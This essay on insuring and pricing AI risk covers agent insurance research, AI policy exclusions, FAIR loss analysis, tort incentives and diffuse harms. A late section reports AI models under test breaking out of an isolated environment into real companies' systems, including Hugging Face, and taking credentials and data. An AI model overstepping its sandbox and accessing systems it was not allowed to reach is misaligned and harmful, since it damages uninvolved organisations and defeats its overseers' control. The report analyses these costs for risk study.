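| An expert accepts 295 of 300 labels unchanged | Agents' actions in coding tasks | Dollar amounts, which the expert didn't verify |
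| Controls cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72% | Agents' actions in 1,000 coding tasks | Customers, asset values, review costs and losses |

The fall in pricing error is the least informative result. For each simulated task, the researchers drew a hidden probability of failure and generated the trace from it with a little random noise, so the trace predicted the expected loss very well. The competing method was also easy to beat because it charged the same price to a customer with $2,000 of assets at risk and one with $250,000. On 5,000 real coding tasks, the risk score did only modestly better than chance, ranking a failed task above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

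The expert audit shows that the labels are reasonable, but the expert checked labels that were already filled in, which makes agreement more likely. In the reviewed file, the expert fully endorses the explanation of the loss in only 54% of cases and partly endorses it in the rest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the audit doesn't confirm the size of the losses.

The 72% cut in the worst losses is more useful, though it was calculated, not observed. In that calculation, reviewing the riskiest 19% of tasks reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses from roughly $11,000 to $3,100. A simple rule that intervened whenever the agent used a dangerous tool affected 26% of tasks and reduced the average only to $5,000. More accurate premiums didn't reduce it, because a premium only moves a loss from the customer to the insurer.

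Accurate premiums didn't keep the simulated insurer solvent either. Even when it added the full average of the worst 5% of losses to each premium, its income covered claims and costs only 80% of the time, and fewer customers bought the policy.

### Agents with a defined role

Xu and colleagues argue that an agent is insurable only in a defined role, with a fixed kind of task and limited permissions. The retailer's agent qualifies if it can only look up orders and approve refunds of up to $200, but not if the same model also has access to the company's email, web browser and bank account.

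This is supported by a theorem on how many past tasks an insurer needs before pricing by trace is sure to beat a single price for the product. The number grows in proportion to the number of features needed to describe a trace. A defined role limits the possible actions and the length of a task, which caps the number of features. An unrestricted agent has no such cap, so no finite number of past tasks is guaranteed to be enough.

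Even if the theorem holds, an insurer may be able to price an unrestricted agent. It could compress the agent's behaviour into a few summary measures, and the researchers accept that this might predict losses. They object on contractual grounds, with good reason, that a claims adjuster couldn't defend the choice of measures and the customer couldn't tell which activities the policy covered. The theorem also assumes that tasks are independent and that the pattern of losses stays the same, which a faulty model update would violate even for an agent in a narrow role.

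### Adverse selection

A single price for all agents can also drive away low-risk customers, a problem economists call adverse selection. Suppose half of an insurer's customers have careful safeguards and expected losses of $2,000 a year, and the other half have expected losses of $10,000. The insurer can't tell them apart, so it charges everyone $6,000. The careful customers would pay $3,000 at most, so they leave, and the insurer has to raise its price to $10,000 for those who remain. Xu and colleagues reproduced adverse selection in their simulation, where a flat price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 a task.

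Tests could help the insurer tell the two groups apart. Trout and colleagues cite researchers who tried to extract copyrighted text from several developers' models of similar ability and age. The results varied widely, apparently because of differences in safeguards. An applicant who knows the test in advance can prepare for it, so the insurer would need to keep changing the test questions. Questionnaires are a weaker check because applicants often answer them wrongly, by mistake or on purpose.

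### Silent cover and the spread of exclusions

Most insurers aren't testing agents yet. Many cover AI without having decided to, through policies that neither name nor exclude it, which is known as silent cover. Trout and colleagues report that silent cover made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. The figure must be rough, because they also quote a view that many insurers don't know how exposed they are.

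Insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. In January 2026 Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for commercial general liability policies. These policies cover claims for injury, property damage and certain other wrongs, such as defamation. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes the forms:

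- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work.

Verisk defines generative AI as a machine-learning model, trained on data, that can create content or responses. It based this on definitions from government sources and insurance regulators, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The retailer's agent clearly fits this definition. An invented refund policy wouldn't normally lead to a general liability claim, but the broadest exclusion form could matter if the agent defamed a customer or gave dangerous advice about a product.

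The words "arising out of" are also broad. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over the scope of the new exclusions. Rosanes (2026) explains in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a contractor who used AI for one estimate might lose cover for a later claim on that project. The insurer W.R. Berkley has a broader exclusion, for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which a plaintiff's accusation alone might trigger.

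It's hard to say how many customers have lost cover. Rosanes (2026) reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records of AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025. These records are regulatory filings, although the article's headline, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, refers to policies. An insurer that files one exclusion in 40 states adds at least 40 records, even if it never uses the wording in a policy.

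Some insurers may exclude AI risks rather than price them. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, says that more than 60 insurers filed for exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. Yet AIG, one of those insurers, said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's exclusion forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

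### AI policies on sale

A few insurers sell cover that names AI explicitly. Allen describes several of the products.

| Seller | What the policy covers | Reported limit or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model performs worse than an agreed accuracy or error rate | Insurer and customer must agree a measure for a specific use |
| Armilla | Underperformance, hallucinations and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million |
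| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | Aimed at medium-sized and large companies |
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents | Up to $50 million |
| AXA XL | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act | Excludes users of third-party services such as ChatGPT |

AXA XL's restriction would probably exclude the retailer if it rents its model from another company. The insurer can inspect a customer's own model much more easily than a rented one.

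Even a policy that names AI could leave some of the retailer's losses uncovered. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude failures of the underlying model, including hallucinations, because thousands of customers may share the same model. An adjuster would then have to decide whether an invented refund policy came from the model or from the retailer's instructions to it. To do so, the adjuster might have to rerun the conversation on the model without those instructions, which is possible only if the retailer kept detailed logs.

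The definition of a single loss matters just as much. Suppose the retailer's policy has a $25,000 deductible for each loss, and the faulty update costs the retailer $150,000 in a weekend through a thousand payments of $150. The insurer pays $125,000 if the weekend counts as one loss, but nothing if each payment counts as a separate loss. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies should state whether similar errors with a shared source count as one loss.

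### Whether the risk can be estimated

Allen reads the retreat as a sign that insurers can't yet price AI. He relies on an October 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, which found that generative AI failed three of nine standard criteria for insurability. In his detailed discussion, Allen gives the three as the largest possible loss, the average loss, and the gap between what customers and insurers know, but his summary lists loss frequency instead of average loss.

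His evidence on average loss is the range of known cases, from 812 Canadian dollars for a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. This range shows that AI in general has no useful average loss, but an insurer doesn't need one because it can price AI agents that handle refunds separately from model developers.

Insurers would also have reasons to exclude AI even if they could estimate the risk. Their existing premiums never included a charge for it, and an exclusion lets them restore the cover for an additional premium. But broad exclusions also have a commercial drawback. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expects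 some insurers to charge extra for AI instead of excluding it.

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insurability would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". According to Allen, they note that existing policies pay some AI claims and expect a dedicated market to develop, as one did for cyber. Companies could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO excluded cyber risks from general liability policies, but Rosanes found no equivalent AI policy among those that state-licensed insurers sell on standard terms.

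In a 2025 study that Allen discusses, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff conclude that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, checked customers' security superficially, and may have financed ransomware gangs by reimbursing ransoms. A market for AI cover could therefore grow large without anyone learning to estimate the risk well. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standardised reports of AI incidents. Allen is more hopeful about insurance but also wants an incident database.

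Trout and colleagues offer two reasons for optimism. They say nuclear insurers set remarkably accurate prices by the 1970s with very little data. This is encouraging, but a nuclear plant runs for decades on much the same design, while AI developers replace their systems within months. They also note that some cyber insurers did far better than others when ransomware surged. The gap in loss ratios between the best and worst quartiles of large US cyber insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. Careful underwriting may explain some of this, but ranking 20 insurers by their results will always produce a gap, and heavy-tailed losses make it wider. The evidence would be more convincing if the same insurers had the lowest loss ratios every year.

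On balance, the exclusions reflect what insurers have built so far more than what they could estimate. A refund agent's ordinary mistakes are frequent enough to measure in tests. The pessimists have a better case for rare and expensive failures, and current policies partly avoid that problem by capping the payout. An insurer that sells a $50 million policy is willing to risk that much, but it may have misjudged the odds.

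Loss experience would be better evidence, but no insurer appears to have published a loss ratio for its AI policies, although Munich Re has sold them since 2018. Xu and colleagues say there is no record yet of settled claims for AI agents. Trout and colleagues want regulators to collect policy numbers, premiums and loss ratios, as US regulators did for cyber insurance. Even so, a few years of low losses wouldn't show that premiums are adequate. If a failure that hits most policyholders has a 5% chance of happening each year, there is a 77% chance of five years without one, and loss ratios will look excellent throughout that time.

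## Counting losses that fall on people outside the firm

A low loss ratio wouldn't prove that AI agents do little harm, because insurers pay only for harm that leads to a claim. FAIR analyses have the same gap. A company's estimate of its own losses from an AI system can be accurate and still be tiny compared with the damage the system does to other people.

### Whose loss FAIR and insurers record

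A FAIR analyst counts only the losses of the primary stakeholder, which in a company's own analysis is the company. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1* defines a secondary stakeholder as anyone else the event might affect, such as a customer whose private data leaks.

The factor tree does not count a customer's own loss, because secondary loss covers only what other people's reactions cost the company. The Open Group suggests viewing these people as "Secondary Threat Agents" once they react. In its payment processor example, the processor offers fraud victims credit monitoring to limit its own further losses. A victim's $5,000 loss does not add to the total if the victim does not react.

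Some harms can be hard to fit into FAIR. A hiring model that wrongly rejects an applicant doesn't damage anything the employer owns. The Open Group's definition of an asset also covers acts that create a liability, so an analyst can include the rejection, but only as a possible lawsuit or fine.

Similarly, an actuary who fits a model to liability claims estimates only the harm that people will successfully claim for, which may be much less than the harm they suffer.

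### How $50 million of harm becomes a $2.5 million loss

Suppose an AI system does $50 million of harm to the public in a year. There is a 40% chance that somebody traces the harm to the firm. If they do, there is a 25% chance that the victims pursue it, and victims who pursue it recover half of what they lost. With these illustrative figures, the firm's expected loss is:

$50 million × 40% × 25% × 50% = $2.5 million

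The firm has a 90% chance of paying nothing and a 10% chance of paying $25 million, so its expected payment is $2.5 million, or 5% of the $50 million in harm. If its insurance policy has a $10 million limit and no deductible, the insurer's expected payout is $1 million, or 2% of the harm.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish between injurers who never reach court and injurers who reach court but don't pay the appropriate damages. Here the first problem is larger, because it reduces $50 million to $5 million before any dispute over the amount of damages.

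The firm's choice of safeguards depends heavily on which figure it uses. The table covers each measure separately and excludes legal fees and lost customers.

| Measure | Annual cost | Effect | Firm's saving | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | $100,000 | Cuts harm by 10% | $250,000 | $5 million |
| Human review | $2 million | Cuts harm by 40% | $1 million | $20 million |
| Full redesign | $15 million | Cuts harm by 20% | $500,000 | $10 million |
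| Keeping fewer logs | None | Halves the chance of tracing | $1.25 million | None |

The filter is worth buying whether we count only the firm's losses or everyone's, and the redesign isn't worth buying in either case. Human review prevents $10 of harm for every dollar it costs, but the firm would lose money on it, because this firm won't pay more than five cents to prevent a dollar of harm. Its most profitable option is to keep fewer logs, which prevents claims without preventing any harm. Anyone reviewing a FAIR analysis should therefore check whether each measure prevents harm or only prevents claims.

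### What data breaches suggest

Data breaches offer some evidence that claims don't always rise and fall with harm. Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti (2014), in *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation*, found that the odds of a lawsuit were 3.5 times higher when people suffered financial harm, but six times lower when the firm offered free credit monitoring. Firms that offer monitoring may differ in other ways, and monitoring can help a victim catch fraud early. But monitoring doesn't retrieve the data, so harm seems unlikely to fall as much as lawsuits do.

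Comparing victims' losses with a firm's costs in dollars is much harder. After a 2017 breach exposed the data of about 147 million people, the credit bureau Equifax agreed to a settlement with up to $425 million for consumers, or about $2.90 per person exposed. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that identity theft caused losses of $16.4 billion among 23.9 million victims in 2021, an average of nearly $700, although banks reimburse many of these losses. At that average, the full $425 million would cover the losses of about one in 240 of the people exposed.

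Nobody knows whether the breach caused that many thefts. US prosecutors blamed Chinese military hackers, who may have wanted the data for espionage rather than fraud. Victims of identity theft usually can't tell which of several breaches gave the thief their data. This makes it hard for them to sue and for researchers to estimate how much the public lost from a particular breach.

### When the harm is larger than the firm

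Even a firm that is always sued can't lose more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who faces a possible $100,000 liability and treats it exactly like a $30,000 one. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

Suppose the AI system did $5 billion of harm instead of $50 million. With the same probabilities, the firm would have a 10% chance of owing $2.5 billion. If the firm had only $200 million in assets, its expected loss would be $20 million, and the share of the harm it expected to pay would fall from 5% to 0.4%. An analyst could enter the full $2.5 billion in a FAIR model, because FAIR doesn't cap losses at the firm's assets. But the firm's owners would have no financial reason to spend money preventing the part of the loss that the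 firm couldn't pay.

Shavell's model has four quantities: the cost of taking care, *x*; the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, which falls as care increases; the harm, *L*; and the firm's assets, *y*. The best level of care for society minimises:

x + p(x) × L

If the firm must pay for every accident and is indifferent to risk, it roughly minimises:

x + p(x) × y

When *y* is smaller than *L*, the firm stops spending on care too early.

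How much a safeguard saves a firm also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it took proper care, while under negligence it pays only if it didn't. Suppose a $2 million safeguard would halve the annual chance of a $1 billion accident, from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year, so a court would regard buying it as proper care. Buying it would save the firm an average of 0.5% of its assets a year under strict liability, but 1% under negligence, because the firm would no longer be liable for the accident.

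| Firm's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0.5 million | $1 million |
| $300 million | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| $1 billion | $5 million | $10 million |

The smallest firm wouldn't spend the $2 million under either rule, and the $300 million firm would spend it only under the negligence rule. That is an argument for the negligence rule, but a court applying it has to know what proper care is, which is difficult for a technology that changes every few months.

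Limited assets also reduce the incentive to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. The largest AI companies are also struggling to buy as much cover as they want, according to Tufts Now, which warns that lawsuits could bankrupt many companies unless they can share the risk.

### Measuring harm in the Rytr case

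In September 2024 the FTC brought a case against Rytr, alleging that its AI writing service, which could produce consumer reviews, gave subscribers the means to deceive shoppers. Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. In *New Case Study in AI Risk Quantification*, written for the FAIR Institute, Lebo and Wan propose using the institute's AI playbook, FAIR-AIR, to support the dissent.

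They suggest estimating the frequency of harm from consumer reviews, complaints and performance data. They write that if fewer than 1% of Rytr's users reported problems, that would challenge the idea of material harm. But Rytr's users are the people generating reviews with it, and a subscriber who posts a thousand fake ones may be happy with the product. The shoppers who believe those reviews have probably never heard of Rytr, so they can't complain about it.

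The case study does not make clear whose loss it is measuring. It moves between Rytr's users, consumers in general and possible commercial liability, and gives no figures for any of them. An analysis of harm to shoppers would need the number of fake reviews that subscribers published, the number of purchases those reviews changed, and the average loss on each. As Lebo and Wan acknowledge, it would also have to subtract the fake reviews that people would have written anyway, since the tool makes existing cheats more productive.

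The FTC, by then chaired by Ferguson, set aside its settlement with Rytr on 22 December 2025, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concludes that the complaint didn't adequately allege any consumer injury. The complaint alleged that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but not that anybody had published them. That objection is reasonable in law, where the agency has to make its case, but a risk analyst shouldn't record it as an estimate that the harm was zero.

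### The AI tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face had told the police about the intrusion without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

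OpenAI identified itself as the source of the attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI investigated internally, asked Hugging Face to revoke OpenAI's credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack.

OpenAI then used 3 million hours of processor time to investigate. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) cites experts who valued that time at $4 million to $15 million, although OpenAI may have taken it from its existing research budget. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and introduced safeguards that add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). An analyst shouldn't attribute all of that to the incident, because OpenAI said the safeguards weren't a direct reaction to it and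 had separately judged an unreleased model to be a critical cybersecurity risk.

Hugging Face had to rebuild infrastructure, replace credentials and hire forensic experts, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. There appears to be no public figure for the cost.

| Cost | Who bore it | Would OpenAI's own analysis include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating the models' actions | OpenAI | Yes, as a response cost |
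| Paused training and extra monitoring | OpenAI | Partly, since it had other reasons for them |
| Rebuilding systems, new credentials, forensics | Hugging Face | Only if OpenAI compensates it |
| Damage at four other services the agents breached | Those services | Only if they make a claim or OpenAI offers to pay |

Rather than sue OpenAI, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked it for full records of what the models did and $100 million of computing power for building cyber defences (TechSpot, 2026, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). The computing power would be for developers and researchers generally, so the $100 million is not an estimate of Hugging Face's losses. If $100 million is the price customers would pay and OpenAI earns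 the 70% margin that Forlini cites, providing the computing power would cost OpenAI $30 million.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had contacted two of them by 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

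If Anthropic hadn't looked, its analysis of these incidents would probably have recorded no loss. The chance of tracing, 40% in the earlier example, can therefore vary even when the harm is the same. For these incidents, it depended mostly on whether the developer searched its own records and told the victims, which added to the developer's costs.

The Hugging Face incident also shows that a firm's loss can be larger than the harm to others. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Forlini expects its handling of the incident to affect the share price. A small fall in the value of such a large company could easily exceed Hugging Face's repair bill. A developer's loss therefore doesn't set a lower or upper limit on the harm to outsiders.

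Insurance may not settle who pays for these losses. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* (Insurance Business) argues that policies don't specify who is liable when an autonomous agent acts outside its intended limits, and that whether the victim's own policy covers the loss depends on how it defines the triggering event.

### Analysing the public's loss

The simplest remedy is to repeat the analysis with the public as the party that bears the loss. FAIR's arithmetic works just as well for this, and the analyst can report both results together, $2.5 million for the firm and $50 million for everyone.

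The two figures shouldn't be added together. When the firm pays a victim $1 million, the money moves from one party to the other, and the $50 million already includes the victim's original loss. Fines and most sales lost to a competitor are also transfers. Legal fees and investigators' time are additional costs, because the lawyers and investigators could have done other work instead.

A regulator or public hospital could act on the larger figure directly, but a private company's finance director would still see a review that costs $2 million and saves the company $1 million.

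Under the Duty of Care Risk Analysis standard (DoCRA), a company's analysts should consider everyone a risk could harm and reduce the risk to a level that those people and the authorities would find appropriate. A safeguard shouldn't be a greater burden than the risk it addresses. This resembles the negligence test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which it is negligent to omit a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm. By this test, human review is warranted because it would cost $2 million and the expected harm is $20 million.

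A company has a selfish reason to use DoCRA, since the analysis could help it show a court that it took reasonable care. But the same document could show that the company foresaw the harm and did nothing. DoCRA assessments commonly rate likelihood and impact on short numerical scales, which brings back the problems of multiplying ordinal scores. The company also chooses the ratings, so the method works best for firms that already want to protect outsiders.

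### Making firms pay more of the cost

Changing the law could bring the firm's loss closer to the harm. If victims recover only 5% of their losses on average, a court could in theory multiply their damages by 20. The firm in the example would then have a 10% chance of paying $500 million, and its expected loss would be the full $50 million. But if it had only $200 million in assets, its expected loss would be only $20 million.

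Compulsory insurance is one answer to limited assets. Shavell finds that it leads firms to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe their precautions and adjust the premium. If insurers can't, firms may take less care than they would without it. A utility worth $200 million that must carry $1 billion of cover has less reason to pay for extra inspections, because the insurer will bear the loss. The effect of compulsory cover on AI developers would therefore depend on whether insurers' tests can distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

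A government could instead require firms to hold enough assets to pay for the harm they might do. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that this requirement may wrongly keep out firms with few assets. His earlier article describes a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but has an expected loss of only $100,000. A small firm might be able to pay the expected loss but still not have enough assets to meet the requirement.

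Legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who contributed to Trout and colleagues, proposes a different use of damages in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts cannot collect more in damages after a disaster than the developer's assets and insurance cover. Weil therefore wants courts to impose punitive damages after smaller accidents, based on the larger disaster the developer's conduct risked.

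Suppose a certain kind of failure causes 100 accidents with $10 million of harm for every disaster with $100 billion of harm. Dividing the disaster among the accidents gives:

$100 billion / 100 = $1 billion of punitive damages for each accident

A developer with $5 billion could not pay for the disaster, but it could pay $1 billion after an accident, so it would have a reason to prevent this kind of failure.

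The calculation needs the ratio of accidents to disasters, which nobody knows for a disaster that has never happened. If the true ratio were 1,000 to one, the correct award would be $100 million, and a $1 billion award could drive a useful product off the market. Some disasters may also come without any smaller accidents beforehand. American law is another obstacle, because courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The award here is also 100 times the compensatory damages, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional.

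Large awards could also discourage developers from looking for accidents. Suppose a developer finds an accident that outsiders have only a 5% chance of tracing back to the company. Reporting it could cost $1 billion in punitive damages, while the developer would expect to pay $50 million on average if it kept quiet. A legislature could offer a discount for reporting, but without a separate penalty for concealment, the discount would have to exceed 95% to make reporting cost less.

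## Estimating harms spread thinly over many people

An AI system can cause diffuse harm, making millions of people slightly worse off without any noticeable event to count. For example, a biased screening model may turn away a few more qualified applicants than an unbiased one would, chatbots may make some users emotionally dependent on them, and large amounts of synthetic news may erode people's trust in information, including true information. Penalties for concealing accidents don't help with diffuse harm because there is no accident to conceal.

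### Where frequency and magnitude break down

To multiply frequency by magnitude, an analyst has to define an event, find its cause and value the harm.

| Harm | Defining the event | Finding the cause | Valuing the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased screening | Possible, since every rejection has a date | Fails for individuals, since a fair model would also reject most of them | Possible, from the cost of a dearer loan or a lost job |
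| Emotional dependence | Fails, since it builds up over months | Hard, since lonely people may seek out chatbots | Hard, though surveys measure well-being |
| Erosion of trust | Fails, since trust declines gradually | Hard, since politics and other media also affect trust | Fails, since trust has no market price |

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes people coming to rely on AI for emotional support through routine use, without seeking it, and recommends regulating the long-term pattern of behaviour rather than the single session. Sessions are also the wrong thing to count when estimating this harm, because a log of a user's conversations might not contain one that looks harmful.

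The cause is also uncertain. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Users who stayed heavily engaged spent less time with other people in person and reported lower well-being. The indirect associations were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 on a standardised scale. An effect that small would be undetectable in any one user but could matter across millions. However, the study did not assign chatbot use at random, so a third factor, such as a worsening social life, could explain both the heavy use and the lower well-being. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more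 habit-forming than the AI companion.

Existing records capture little of the harm that is spread thinly over many people. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues warn in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that AI companies may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects and would have to rely on reports from the people affected. They say it is still an unsolved problem how to count harm that one model causes across many people. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' securities filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to social systems, such as disinformation. They suggest this is because such harms rarely give any individual a claim, and so rarely cost the company anything.

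Researchers who build quantitative models of AI risk have also mostly left out diffuse harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, developed at the nonprofit SaferAI, that starts from a specific sequence of events. Murray and colleagues do not claim that it applies to diffuse risks such as labour market disruption. Jackson and colleagues exclude labour displacement and algorithmic bias, though they think some of their questions may apply to those harms too.

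### Twenty thousand missing loans

Suppose a lending model handles 10 million applications a year, each from a different person, and wrongly lowers the approval rate by 0.2 percentage points, from 60% to 59.8%. Everyone who misses out borrows elsewhere at an extra cost of $500. With these illustrative figures, the harm is:

10,000,000 × 0.2% = 20,000 people

20,000 × $500 = $10 million a year

None of the wrongly rejected applicants has a claim worth bringing, because a lawyer would cost more than the $500 each of them lost. They also can't tell that the error caused their rejection, since the lender rejects 4.02 million people a year and only about one in 200 would have got a loan without it. A class action could pool the claims, but somebody would first have to discover the error. The whole $10 million is therefore likely to be third-party harm that never appears in the lender's accounts.

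An incident log won't reveal the error, since every rejection looks normal. The lender needs a comparison group. It could assign some applicants at random to its old process and compare the approval rates. If each group has n applicants, the 95% margin of error for the difference is:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / n)

With 10,000 applicants in each group, the margin is 1.4 percentage points, about seven times the effect. With a million in each, the margin falls to 0.14 points. If the lender then observed a difference of 0.2 points, the range would be 0.06 to 0.34 points, or roughly $3 million to $17 million a year. Few lenders have enough applicants for that, but a regulator could combine data from many lenders that use the same model.

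A lower approval rate doesn't prove the rejections are wrong, because the new model may be better at predicting who won't repay. To check, the lender could approve a random sample of the applicants the model would reject and see how many repay. This would also reveal errors that cancel out in the approval rate. If the model wrongly rejects 50,000 people and wrongly approves 30,000 others, approvals still fall by 20,000, but 50,000 people have lost out.

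### Attributable fractions

Epidemiologists face the same problem with second-hand smoke, since a doctor usually can't say whether it caused a particular heart attack. They instead estimate what share of all cases would disappear without the exposure, which they call the population attributable fraction:

PAF = P × (RR − 1) / (1 + P × (RR − 1))

P is the share of people exposed, and RR, the relative risk, is their risk divided by the risk for everyone else. If we set the unexposed risk at 1, the population's average risk is 1 + P × (RR − 1), and the part above 1 is the excess. The fraction is the excess divided by the average risk. If a third of people are exposed and exposure raises their risk by 20%, the fraction is 0.067 / 1.067, or 6.25%.

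*Global, regional, and national prevalence of second-hand smoke and attributable disease burden* (Flor, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) used this formula for nine health outcomes. It estimated that 2.71 billion people were exposed to second-hand smoke in 2023 and that the exposure caused 1.66 million deaths, with an uncertainty range of 1.33 to 2.07 million. A 2011 study had estimated about 600,000 deaths a year, well below that range, partly because it covered fewer diseases. The choice of which harms to include can therefore affect an estimate more than statistical error does.

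The estimated harm also depends on the baseline. *Invisible exposure, visible harm* lists estimates of 6.7 to 8.9 million deaths a year from air pollution, which differ partly in how clean they assume the air could be. The lender must also choose a baseline, since its model may look harmful compared with a perfect model but not compared with the staff it replaced.

For an AI version, researchers would need to know who was exposed, what happened to them, and what happened to similar people who weren't exposed. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) note that most data on AI use come from the platforms, which record only their own users. They compare this to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. They outline a one-year study of teenagers with no history of depression, which would measure chatbot use from app logs and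 adjust for earlier mental health, family circumstances and friendships. Even so, the chatbot would probably change during the study, and teenagers prone to depression might seek it out.

Suppose the study found that 20% of teenagers used chatbots heavily and that their risk of depression was 10% higher. The attributable fraction would be about 2%. If the extra risk arose only because unhappy teenagers chose chatbots, the true fraction would be zero.

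Parikh and colleagues also distinguish personal exposure, such as using a chatbot, from ambient exposure, such as having an algorithm score a credit application. Ambient exposure is harder to study because there may be no unexposed people to use as a comparison. If every lender adopts the same model, researchers will have to compare periods before and after it was introduced, or places that adopted it at different times.

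### Damage functions

Climate economists use a damage function, a formula that converts warming into lost income. They estimate how much an extra ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet, how much output that warming destroys each year, and what those future losses are worth today. The result is called the social cost of carbon.

Burke, Zahid and colleagues (2026) used this approach to estimate that US emissions since 1990 had caused $500 billion of damage in India, with a range of $180 billion to $1.3 trillion. They also traced damage to individual companies. According to Stanford University's *Past greenhouse gas emissions will cost global economy trillions* (2026), emissions from Saudi Aramco's oil between 1988 and 2015 had done $3 trillion of damage worldwide by 2020. That figure is nearly five times as large as it would be without the delayed effects of hot years. The researchers had to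 decide how to divide responsibility between the company that produces oil and the people who burn it.

Estimates of the cost per ton vary even more. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* has a baseline of $66, while Bilal and Känzig (2024) put the cost above $1,200 in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*. They attribute their larger damages to measuring the effect of global temperature rather than each country's own, because global temperature is more closely linked to extreme weather.

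To build a damage function for trust, researchers would need to measure how much synthetic news people see, survey the same people's trust repeatedly, and find places where exposure changed for reasons unrelated to trust. They would also need a separate function for each kind of content, because a million AI-written recipes won't affect trust as much as a million false election reports, whereas a ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on global temperature wherever it comes from. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues for making AI companies pay for the costs they impose on others, but concedes that the harm from biased systems is difficult to trace and price. Since serious estimates still differ 18-fold after decades of climate economics, a first damage function for AI could probably only distinguish harms in the millions of dollars from harms in the billions.

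### What people would pay to be rid of it

Economists can also ask people to put a dollar value on a harm. For a free product, they usually ask users how much money they would accept to give it up. *What is Generative AI Worth?* reports that in March 2026, US adults wanted an average of $124.50 to go without AI chatbots for a month. Over 12 months and 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion. The median was only $11.40, so a minority of people who value chatbots highly account for most of the total.

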